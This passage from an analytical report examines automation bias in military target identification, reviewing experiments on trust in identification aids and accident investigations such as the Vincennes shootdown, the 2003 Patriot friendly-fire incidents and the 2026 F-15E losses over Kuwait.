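where z turns a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. A participant who shoots 84 per cent of enemies and 16 per cent of friends has a sensitivity of 2 and a bias of 0. Another who shoots 93 per cent of enemies and 31 per cent of friends also has a sensitivity of 2, but a bias of −0.5. Both are equally good at telling the targets apart, but the second is readier to shoot.

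The best bias depends on the payoff for each outcome and on the share of targets that are enemies. An "unknown" signal changes that share. If the signal raises the probability of an enemy from 50 to 80 per cent, the odds rise from 1:1 to 4:1, and an ideal shooter needs only a quarter as much visual evidence before firing. Participants rely on the signal too much if their readiness to shoot rises by more than this, and too little if it rises by less.

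In the first experiment, participants had trouble estimating how reliable the device was. Those who believed it was reliable tended to trust it, and those who trusted it tended to rely on it, but beliefs about reliability did not correlate strongly with reliance. Someone could therefore depend heavily on a poor device or neglect a good one. Participants trusted and relied on the device appropriately once the researchers told them its true reliability. Bryant's summary gives the direction of this effect but not its size, so readers can't estimate from it how many wrongful shots disclosure would prevent.

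The second experiment compared ways of activating the device and of giving its answer. These generally did not change how much participants relied on the device, but they did change how much participants trusted it, so results from a simulated device may not carry over exactly to a real one. In the third experiment, which tested displays, participants distinguished targets better when a symbol dimmed and broke up as reliability fell. They relied on the device more appropriately when the display combined the identification and its reliability than when it showed them separately.

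### Boxes around some of the targets

The same researchers later studied a simulated camera system that marks possible targets. In *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, 28 soldiers detected and identified human figures in a virtual environment, with and without the system. The system was more likely to detect one kind of figure than another, so a mark also hinted at the figure's identity.

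In Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*, Jamieson and Hollands described experiments in which soldiers looked through the sight of a modified rifle and saw yellow boxes around some of the figures. The researchers told them beforehand how reliable the system was, usually between 50 and 100 per cent, and which kind of figure it detected more readily. Hollands said that soldiers detected targets much better with the system than without it, whichever way it was biased. Soldiers who knew about the bias were also more likely to identify figures in line with it.

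Using a known bias in this way is sensible, but it shifts some of the errors. If the system boxes 80 per cent of friends and 40 per cent of enemies, an enemy is three times as likely as a friend to have no box. The boxes protect most friends, but the 20 per cent without one look more hostile to a soldier who knows these rates than they would with no system.

Jamieson concluded that the software can be useful without being as good as a soldier, as long as a person still pulls the trigger and understands the software's weaknesses. The improvement in detection supports his conclusion. Whether soldiers also make fewer identification errors depends on how they treat the figures without boxes, especially if some of them are civilians.

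### Nine thousand people and ten aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a much larger experiment with members of the public. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail.

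After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, each participant judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with ten or seven seconds for each. After answering, most received advice from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst and could then keep or change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing and training. In about one round in nine, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

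Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. After AI advice, people with the lowest scores switched in an estimated 20 per cent of rounds. The rate peaked at 25 per cent for people with somewhat higher scores, then fell to 16 per cent for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

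| Measure of AI background | Switching at lowest score | Peak | Switching at highest score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The curve shows how willing people were to change their minds, not how often they relied too much on the AI. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right or wrong, so a switch could correct a mistake as well as cause one. A group that switched in 16 per cent of rounds might have been good at spotting bad advice or just stubborn.

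The right-hand end of the curve is also based on few people. Three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on the index, where the highest recorded score was 0.86, and only 25 of the 9,016 answered both knowledge questions fully correctly. The evidence is therefore stronger for the rise in switching from low to moderate background than for the exact level to which switching falls among experts.

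Other factors had modest effects. After AI advice, participants switched their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, and 1.7 points more often when they were told that the algorithm had been extensively tested. They switched about one point less often for each additional practice round they had got right.

When advisers had extensive testing and training, participants switched their answers most often for the human analyst. They preferred the algorithm only when the adviser was still in training, so they were not simply deferring to machines. Replacing a human adviser with software may therefore leave people about as likely to accept bad advice as before. If so, the number of errors depends mainly on which adviser gives more bad advice.

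### West Point cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

To measure automation bias, Kahn and colleagues counted the trials in which the AI's wrong advice led someone to change a correct answer. They used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of these trials, and civilians in 9.0 per cent. A statistical model in the paper gives rates about twice as high, 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

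The two pairs of figures differ because they have different denominators.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Civilians | Cadets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All trials, with right or wrong advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switches to a wrong answer on AI advice | 143 | 20 |
| As a share of all trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Predicted share when the advice was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The lower pair of percentages uses all trials as the denominator, including those in which the advice was right and nobody could have made this error. If half the trials had wrong advice, as the design implies, people switched in 143 of about 796 such trials (18 per cent) and in 20 of about 258 (8 per cent). The model's figures differ slightly from these because they are adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The model's figures are the better measure of how often people accept a machine's mistake.

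Even the higher pair probably understates the difference between the groups. Wrong advice can't mislead someone who has already given the same wrong answer. During practice, cadets got 77 per cent of aircraft right and civilians 52 per cent. If those scores had carried over to the easier rounds, about 10 per cent of the cadets who started with the right answer would have abandoned it, compared with about 35 per cent of the civilians. These estimates are rough because the later rounds had a time limit and hid part of the aircraft.

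The civilians scored 52 per cent in practice, which is close to guessing between two answers, even though they had no time limit and could see the whole aircraft. Someone who is guessing has little reason to defend a first answer. The cadets may therefore have resisted bad advice because they could do the task or were trying harder, and not because they understood AI better. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but a score out of five is a crude measure of skill.

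The cadets scored higher on the AI background index (0.41 on average, compared with 0.25), but the model provides no direct evidence that knowing about AI protected them. After controlling for group, background did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice. The model tested only a linear effect of background, so it could have missed a relationship that rises and then falls.

The groups differed in other ways too. The civilians came from nine countries and took the test in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI advice common. The cadets were 72 per cent male, compared with 43 per cent of the civilians. The course director invited 529 cadets, and the 236 who volunteered received a small amount of course credit. Kahn and colleagues argue that these differences don't prevent a comparison, but they accept that they can't prove that training caused the result. The estimate for the cadets is also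 imprecise, because they produced only 20 cases of automation bias. The 95 per cent confidence interval for their predicted rate is 4.4 to 12.1 per cent, although it doesn't overlap with the civilians' interval of 15.0 to 21.3 per cent.

Kahn and colleagues also point out that cadets paid attention to how well tested an adviser was. Cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser had been tested extensively and in 4.6 per cent when it had not, while civilians barely distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' behaviour as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The overall switching rates in the paper's summary statistics are about twice those in its discussion, so the ratio between the cadets' two rates is more informative than the rates themselves.

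But the description was unrelated to accuracy in this experiment, because the researchers randomised right and wrong advice independently of it. An adviser described as extensively tested was wrong about half the time, as was one described as still in training. The cadets' response would be sensible if such descriptions were usually true, but it would make them easier to mislead if a supplier exaggerated its testing.

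### Did people reject good advice?

The paper reports that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias, occurring in 45.1 per cent of trials for civilians and 44.4 per cent for cadets. These figures almost certainly include many people who agreed with the AI from the start.

Kahn and colleagues counted participants as following advice only if they switched their answer to match it, and as showing aversion if they did not follow correct advice. A participant who correctly identified an aircraft as friendly, got the same answer from the AI and kept it would therefore seem to count as having rejected the advice.

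The totals support this reading. The 45.1 per cent is 718 of 1,592 trials. Only about 796 of the 1,592 had correct advice, so about 90 per cent of the people who received correct advice count as averse to it. For the cadets, the total is 229 of about 258, or 89 per cent. If all of these were real rejections, about nine in ten cadets would have started with the wrong answer, but cadets got 77 per cent right in practice.

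The near-identical percentages for cadets and civilians therefore don't show that the two groups were equally averse. Imagine two groups of 100 people who all receive correct advice:

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right before the advice | 80 | 50 |
| Wrong, then switched | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong, and refused to switch | 10 | 40 |
| Counted as "averse" | 90 | 90 |
| Real refusals among those who were wrong | 50% | 80% |

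Both groups get the same aversion score, although people in group B refused good advice much more often. Calculating the real rate for cadets and civilians would require knowing how many in each group were wrong before they received correct advice.

Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from other reasons for not switching, such as confidence in the first answer. They still conclude that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to accept good advice, and that people in general were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. The published totals don't support either conclusion, but they also don't rule out a high level of aversion to the AI, which could matter a great deal to a force whose crews ignore the accurate software it bought.

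### Aids that are nearly always right

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. People who sometimes see an aid fail have a reason to keep checking it. The finding compares constant with varying accuracy, so it doesn't show that every improvement in accuracy makes users less careful.

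People can show more automation bias and still make fewer mistakes if their aid is more accurate. If an aid is right 98 per cent of the time and its users accept half its errors, they accept one wrong label in every 100. If an aid is right 80 per cent of the time and its users accept a fifth of its errors, they accept four wrong labels in every 100. The more accurate aid is better, even though its users are more than twice as likely to accept any given error.

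This advantage can disappear when conditions change. If snow or a new type of camouflage reduces the better aid's accuracy to 60 per cent, and its users still accept half its errors, they will accept 20 wrong labels in every 100. A crew that had long seen the aid perform well in the desert could then be slower to notice the drop in accuracy. The aircraft experiments couldn't test for this, because participants received advice on at most ten aircraft and had feedback only in the practice rounds.

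### Danger, fatigue and missing alerts

Participants in the aircraft experiments were in no danger and faced no penalty for wrong answers. Real crews have strong reasons to fear missing a threat, which could make them more willing to accept a "hostile" label than a "friendly" one. The published rates of automation bias combine responses to both labels, so they can't be used to tell whether bad advice was more likely to lead to wrongful engagements or to missed threats.

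An experiment without machine advice suggests how fear might affect identification. Bryant describes a test in which 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided whether each soldier they met was a friend, a neutral or an enemy. Before some blocks of trials, they read that there was a general threat in the area. The warning made them more likely to report enemies. It did not significantly improve their recognition of real enemies, but it slightly increased the number of friends and neutrals they labelled hostile. A machine that regularly warned of threats might have the same effect, even on contacts it had not labelled.

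The tests were also short. Cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete the survey, while operators may have to check software labels for hours. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* examined people searching for undersea threats with software that pointed out possible targets. At times of day when participants were alert, they performed no better with the software than without it. Fatigue did not reduce their detection performance when they had the software, or change how they used it.

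However, fatigue made participants more confident in their false alarms. If a commander decides whether to fire partly by asking operators how sure they are, a tired operator might detect as many targets as a rested one but give less useful answers. Participants' trust in the software also fell with fatigue or use, while their distrust stayed the same, so a single trust score may miss part of how operators' attitudes change over a shift.

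The aircraft experiments also couldn't measure errors of omission, in which the absence of an alert misleads someone, because participants couldn't revise their answers in the rounds without advice. These errors may be more common with software that searches large numbers of images, because analysts might never open an image in which it has found nothing. The experiments always presented an aircraft to identify, so participants never had to notice one for themselves.

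Kahn and colleagues also left the harder rounds out of their measure of automation bias. In these rounds one of the three features was completely hidden, so participants couldn't check the advice by eye. The exclusion makes sense, because it would be unfair to blame participants for accepting advice they couldn't verify. But a crew is most likely to need help in such cases, and the survey of 9,000 people found that respondents switched more often when the task was harder.

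Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, but soldiers had taken part in earlier experiments with identification aids, including the 28 in the virtual environment. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (2003) reports live-fire trials in which 12 military police soldiers wore goggles that reduced their vision. The West Point study is unusual in counting how often wrong advice overturned a correct answer, though its participants were students, most of whom had probably never had to identify a real target. Other surveys, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that some military groups trust AI in principle but hold conservative views on how to use and oversee it. Those surveys measure opinions, which may not predict what a crew does with only seconds to decide.

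### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The measure with the best experimental support is to tell users how reliable an aid is. In the Toronto experiment, telling some participants the true figure led them to rely on the device more appropriately. For this to work in the field, the figure must be correct for the current conditions. If the US Air Force had told operators that its overconfident test software was 90 per cent reliable, they would have made more errors.

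One overall figure may not be enough either, because it doesn't show whether an aid more often mistakes friends for enemies or misses enemies. The soldiers in the virtual environment used information about which targets the system detected more readily, so disclosing both error rates should be possible. Users of the rifle device would also need to know how many civilians were in the area.

Display design can help users apply this information, as the dimming symbol did in the third Toronto experiment. Longer explanations from the software are less certain to help. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, who found that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. According to the review, the most effective designs encourage users to examine the software's answer critically and check it independently.

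Training may reduce automation bias. The cadets' lower rate could reflect their military education, but it could also come from greater skill at the task, more effort or the three years between the surveys. A stronger test would assign soldiers at random to different training courses and compare how they handled both right and wrong advice. In the nine-country survey, people with a little AI background switched more often than people with almost none. This suggests that a brief introduction to AI could make some operators overconfident, so the test should include short courses as well as long ones.

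Having operators commit to an answer before they see the machine's advice is a plausible remedy, but the aircraft experiments did not test it, because every participant answered first and there was no comparison group that saw the AI's label at the outset. If answering first does make people check the picture more carefully, the rates of 8.3 and 18.2 per cent understate the bias to expect from systems that display a label as soon as a contact appears. The procedure also adds a delay. Participants had up to ten seconds for their first answer, and while an analyst reviewing satellite images can easily take that long, an air defence crew facing a missile may not have the time.

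These remedies will help little if operators are not really free to disagree with the machine. Kahn and colleagues warn that standing procedures could require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. A well-trained operator who followed such a procedure would pass on the machine's mistakes even without automation bias.

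## Accident investigations in air defence

Air defence crews have used automatic classification for decades. In most of their systems, a computer checks every radar track against fixed rules written by engineers, such as the range of speeds, heights and courses that counts as a ballistic missile. After an accident, an engineer can usually find the rule that produced a wrong label and rewrite it. A classifier trained on examples contains no such rule, so its makers have to retrain it and test it again.

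Accidents with the older systems show how crews treat a contact that doesn't answer, how much they check when they have a minute to decide, and what happens when a system built for one mix of contacts is used on another. None of this depends on how the computer arrived at its label. The accidents can't show how accurate a trained classifier would be. In his preface to *Patriot Wars* (2017), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Paul Scharre similarly argues that armed forces adopting more autonomous systems can draw on decades of experience with automation.

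### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both airliners and fighters. About seven minutes later, the cruiser shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's testimony with data tapes from the ship's Aegis system, which tracks many contacts at once and displays them to the crew.

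The tapes show that Aegis held accurate data pointing towards an airliner, but the system never labelled the aircraft as one. The aircraft was climbing steadily, and from take-off until the missiles hit, its transponder answered in Mode III, the mode that airliners use. The Mode III reply was weak evidence by itself, because Iranian military aircraft sometimes used the same mode and followed airline routes. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis was "never advertised" as able to identify types of aircraft, which remained a matter for human judgement. A common account, that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew overrode it, is therefore only partly right. Its contrast between machine and crew goes back to the first press reports, such as Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*.

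The wrong labels in the system came from people. A standing order told ships to mark every track that began in Iran as "unknown assumed enemy". An operator at a separate IFF console then picked up a reply in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that the ship associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He announced an F-14, and that became the label in the system. Airbus had never delivered an aircraft with Mode II equipment. The console picked up replies within a range window that the operator had to move by hand, and he had placed it over the Bandar Abbas area. The reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground there, because the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far.

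The crew also got the aircraft's height wrong. Shortly before the captain fired, a petty officer began reporting that it was descending towards the ship, although his display would have shown it climbing. The officer advising the captain on air threats passed this on without checking his own display. He told the inquiry that "data to me doesn't mean anything", because he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable. Three other crew members also thought the aircraft was descending, but the inquiry couldn't tell whether they had concluded this independently. A Navy medical team suggested that under stress the petty officer had rejected data that didn't fit the attack he expected.

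The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* identifies another cause, a change of track numbers in the Aegis computer system. The captain knew the airliner as track 4474, but Aegis had matched it to a track from the frigate USS Sides and relisted it as 4131. Aegis had reassigned 4474 to an American jet elsewhere over the Gulf. When the captain asked about 4474, he heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the American jet.

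The captain of the Sides had meanwhile concluded that the contact was an airliner, because it was climbing and gave off no F-14 radar signals. He kept this to himself because he assumed the Aegis cruiser, with its more capable system, had a better picture than he did, and this removed an independent check on that system.

Aegis gave the Vincennes crew no advice about the type of aircraft, so they had none to reject, although Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin treat the shootdown as a case of algorithm aversion. The crew left correct data unread and acted on a misleading IFF reply and an answer about the wrong track.

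Their expectation of a fighter had some basis. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the area challenged 150 aircraft by radio. Of these, 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners, even though the region's air traffic control handled at least 1,775 commercial flights in a single week. The ships evidently screened out nearly all airliners before issuing challenges. Based on past challenges, the chance that a challenged aircraft was an airliner would be about 1 per cent.

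The traffic at Bandar Abbas alone gives a very different figure, about a 90 per cent chance that a departing aircraft was an airliner. Ten civilian flights were due to leave that day, and F-14s had been flying one patrol a day. But Flight 655 was the only one of the ten due out before noon, and it left 27 minutes late. That put its departure 13 minutes before the time F-14s had begun their patrols on each of the previous two days. The base rate therefore depended heavily on which earlier flights the crew compared Flight 655 with.

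The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about whether a correct label would have saved the airliner. Crowe thought the contact would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile" without the F-14 label, and the captain would probably have treated it the same way. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. The captain's conduct gives Crist's view some support. He had permission to fire at 20 miles but waited because his ship had detected no radar signals from an F-14. Crowe recommended that the large displays show whether a contact was ascending or descending, and Crist ordered a correction to the rule that marked every track from Iran as an assumed enemy.

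### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system that fires interceptors at missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries were used to stop ballistic missiles, but they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. On the night of 22 to 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile. The battery's crew got no valid identification friend or foe (IFF) reply from the aircraft and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both airmen aboard. Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, notes that the crew could have overridden the computer but trusted it, partly because they lacked proper training.

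Brookings recounts that the British inquiry found several causes, including the computer's rules for classifying targets, the rules for firing, and the battery's automatic operation. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through another battery and had a poor view of the surrounding air traffic. The Register (2004) reports that the British defence minister also found the crew inexperienced and heavily reliant on technology. With a working IFF reply or a better link to headquarters, the crew might have caught the computer's mistake.

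On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The computer had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile and recommended firing. According to a 2019 Center for Naval Analyses report quoted by Brookings, the operator approved the recommendation "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him".

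Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* describes a third incident, in which a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter and the fighter bombed a radar in response. The attackers believed that the battery was an enemy missile site.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of outside advisers to the Pentagon, reviewed all three incidents. It found that the military IFF mode had performed very poorly, a fault that exercises had already shown many times. Links between air defence systems were so weak that a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic, and operators were trained to trust the software. This procedure suited a heavy missile attack, but not a campaign with nine missiles and 41,000 friendly sorties.

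According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot control officers had spent 12 years training mainly for ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of friendly and enemy aircraft had "atrophied".

The U.S. Army Research Laboratory puts Patriot's friendly-fire rate at 18 per cent of engagements, which matches two friendly aircraft out of eleven targets. The same two shootdowns look negligible when the rate is calculated with other denominators.

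| Compared with | Number | Friendly aircraft shot down, as a share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Targets engaged | 11 | 18% |
| Coalition sorties | 41,000 | 0.005% |
| Possible sightings of friendly aircraft by Patriot batteries | Millions | Under 0.0002% |

Patriot's wartime record shows the base-rate effect. It shot down an aircraft on only about one sortie in 20,000, yet nearly a fifth of its targets were friendly. The same batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles, at least eight of them successfully, and none caused any damage. These results support the board's view that Patriot's missile defence was a substantial success.

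The Army's manual now requires crews to engage aircraft in manual mode, in which a person decides whether and when to fire. Crews can still use automatic mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and typically do. But the computer had classified both aircraft shot down in 2003 as missiles. The new rule protects friendly aircraft that the computer classifies as aircraft, but would do much less for one it misclassifies as a missile.

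Having a person approve each shot doesn't solve this either, since the operator in the second 2003 shootdown approved the shot. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who helped the Army study the shootdowns, argued that people are very poor at monitoring an automated system and stepping in when it fails.

A similar mistake happened at sea in December 2024, when an American warship shot down a Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reports that the crew mistook the jet for a missile fired by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. Both airmen ejected safely. Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Navy investigators found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment had contributed.

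### The Black Hawks of 1994

Crews also make these mistakes without a classifier. In 1994, American F-15s shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq after the pilots misidentified them by eye, even though they were close enough to look. *Drie Amerikaanse F-15’s verloren door toedoen van één F-18* (Up in the Sky, 2026) lists the case among its precedents for the losses in Kuwait. Software that recognised helicopter types from images might have helped, because the type would probably have been enough to tell which side the helicopters were on. If the software had given the same wrong answer as the pilots, it would have made them more confident in their mistake.

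### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

At 7.03 a.m. local time on 2 March 2026, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. US Central Command said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake (Antena 3, *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur*, 2026).

Many people took this to mean a missile battery on the ground. As late as 5 March, New Lines Magazine described a Kuwaiti Patriot as the generally accepted cause. By then, the Wall Street Journal had reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles, one at each jet. According to Zougla's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ*, the Journal relied on three people who knew the early findings, and Reuters couldn't confirm its account. The two versions may not conflict.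 Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* points out that American officials had not specified whether the weapons came from the ground or the air, and "air defences" can include fighters. On 10 March, Up in the Sky reported that investigators were still examining whether ground systems had played a part.

Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reported in September that the Congressional Research Service, which does research for the US Congress, counts three of the four F-15Es lost in the campaign as friendly-fire losses. The public information still did not fully explain the misidentification.

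The Wall Street Journal's sources said that Kuwaiti forces were on high alert and declared the jets hostile when they appeared on radar. This account doesn't establish whether a person, a standing rule or a computer made the declaration, whether the jets' transponders replied, or whether the pilot who fired ever saw the jets. The New Lines article mentions AI in its headline but gives no evidence that AI was involved. Until an inquiry establishes what the Kuwaiti displays showed, the case isn't evidence for or against automatic classification.

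Early accounts of shootdowns are often wrong. After the Vincennes shootdown, Crowe said that the airliner had been flying at more than 500 miles per hour, diving, and outside its normal corridor. Fogarty's inquiry found that it was flying at 400 to 475 miles per hour, climbing, and inside the corridor (Los Angeles Times, *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*). All three errors made the airliner look more like an attacking fighter. The early account of the loss of an American F-16 near Iran on 4 December 2026 may also be wrong. Gordon (2026), in *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran*, reported the next day that another American fighter was believed to have shot it down.

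### Hostile drones that got through

On 28 January 2024, a hostile drone struck Tower 22, an American base in Jordan, killing three American troops and wounding dozens. Nobody tried to shoot it down. *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) reported the next day that the defenders may have confused it with an American drone returning to the base at the same time. This explanation came from two unnamed officials describing preliminary accounts, so it is about as firm as the first reports from Kuwait.

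If the officials were right, the defenders mistook the attacking drone for a friendly one because they were expecting one. Firing on fairly weak evidence can make sense when the target is a drone, because shooting down a friendly drone kills no one on board. If letting an attacker through is 99 times as bad as losing a friendly drone, the cost formula sets the threshold for firing at a 1 per cent probability that the drone is hostile. The defenders would need to be sure that the aircraft was unmanned, and the threshold would be higher if falling wreckage could hurt people nearby.

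Some attackers get through without anyone misidentifying them. On 1 March 2026, an Iranian drone hit an American command post at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait and killed six soldiers. *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that an Army review found radar had not detected the drone. A loudspeaker had announced "all clear" about 20 minutes before the strike. A better classifier would have made no difference, because there was no radar detection to classify. If the drone at Tower 22 also went undetected, that case was not an identification error either.

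The strike on Port Shuaiba came about 21 hours before the three F-15Es went down in the same country. Exercises have shown that gunners are more likely to judge the next aircraft hostile after an attack, but applying that finding to the Kuwaiti pilot would be a guess.

### Wrong advice, unread data and no answer

The cases divide roughly according to what the machine offered and what people did with it.

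| Case | What the machine showed | What people believed | Kind of failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tornado, 2003 | Anti-radiation missile | Anti-radiation missile | Wrong advice followed |
| US Navy F/A-18, 2003 | Ballistic missile | Ballistic missile | Wrong advice followed |
| Vincennes, 1988 | Steady climb and a Mode III reply, plus one stray military reply | F-14 diving to attack | Right data left unread, after a misleading cue |
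| Black Hawks, 1994 | No classifier | Hostile helicopters | No usable answer |
| Tower 22, 2024 | Not established | Reportedly a returning American drone | Provisionally, no usable answer |
| F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026 | Not established | Hostile aircraft | Cannot yet be sorted |

A more accurate classifier could have prevented both of the Patriot crews' deadly mistakes if its makers had trained it on friendly jets flying towards a battery and set its threshold for a sky full of friendly aircraft. A fixed-rule system with better rules might have done the same. On the Vincennes, by contrast, the data were already good enough, and the crew needed a display that made the airliner's climb hard to overlook. Software that classified the aircraft would have had to account for the same stray military reply that misled the operator.

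A classifier can add the most in cases with no usable answer, where it replaces a guess. It also makes the Patriot kind of error possible, in which a tired or hurried crew accepts a label that they would have doubted if a colleague had suggested it. This deference can spread beyond the crew using the system, as when the captain of the Sides withheld a correct judgement because he thought the Vincennes had better equipment.

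Missing IFF replies matter in several of these cases and are partly a separate problem from classification. The Defense Science Board wanted the Pentagon to fix the military IFF mode and add safe return corridors for aircraft. Either measure could protect a friendly jet even with an unchanged classifier.

### Errors that nobody investigates

Investigators work backwards from a disaster, so they see only the decisions that ended badly. The nine missile engagements in 2003 involved the same software and the same training to trust it. If those operators also approved the computer's recommendations without checking, no harm resulted and no board of inquiry asked about it. The same behaviour therefore looks efficient when the computer's label is correct and biased when it is wrong.

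Accident investigations can make a useful machine look harmful because they examine only the errors that occurred. For example, crews working alone might commit 40 wrongful engagements in 1,000 decisions. With a machine that gives wrong advice in 20 of those decisions, they might reject the bad advice 15 times, follow it five times and make no other mistakes. Investigators would then examine five shootdowns and find that the crew had trusted a faulty machine in every one. They could not see from those cases that there had been 35 fewer wrongful engagements.

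Averted errors become known only by chance. Coco recounts that in 1983, Soviet early-warning systems reported incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, correctly judged this a false alarm and did nothing. People now cite him as a model of healthy distrust, but the same distrust during a real attack would have been a catastrophic mistake. His case is therefore no more representative than the disasters are.

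Smaller incidents leave less evidence. The Register quotes an account in which a technical representative from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, ran in shouting "Don't shoot!" If his warning stopped a launch, there was no wreck to investigate. In June 1988, a British Airways flight obeyed a warning from the frigate USS Halyburton to turn, which led to a near miss with another airliner. Air traffic controllers in Dubai formally protested, and the Vincennes inquiry included the incident in its findings.

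Shootdowns are also too rare to show whether a repair has worked. If the risk had stayed the same after 2003 and shootdowns occurred independently of one another, another campaign of 41,000 sorties would have had about a 14 per cent chance of passing without one. If the Army had halved the risk, the chance would have been 37 per cent. A campaign without a shootdown would therefore be only 2.7 times as likely with that repair as without it.

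Forces can get better counts of identification errors from decisions that end well. Exercises revealed the weakness in military IFF before anyone died because of it, and crews can repeat an exercise hundreds of times with friendly aircraft whose identity the organisers know. Recordings like those Fogarty's team took from the Vincennes could also show how often crews on uneventful days misread an aircraft's height, or accept a wrong label and then correct it. The Navy's tally of 150 radio challenges was a start, because it included contacts that nobody shot at.

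## Strikes in which AI helped find or select the target

The computers in those air defence accidents labelled radar contacts by fixed rules. Newer software searches drone video for vehicles, ranks entries from target databases and, if Ukrainian investigators are right, guides some drones to a target without an operator. Journalists have linked each kind of software to a strike with reported civilian victims: Barisha in Syria in 2019, Minab in Iran in February 2026, and Zaporizhzhia in Ukraine in July 2026.

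No published evidence shows that a classifier misidentified an object in any of these strikes. The reported failures came before or after classification, so a more accurate classifier might not have prevented them. Most of the evidence comes from journalists' interviews, often with anonymous officials, and is weaker than in the Vincennes case, where investigators had the ship's data tapes.

### Barisha: a vehicle that people had missed

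In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, an American air attack hit a vehicle carrying three men. Two died, and the third, a 35-year-old named Barakat, lost his right arm. He later told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers driving home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results.

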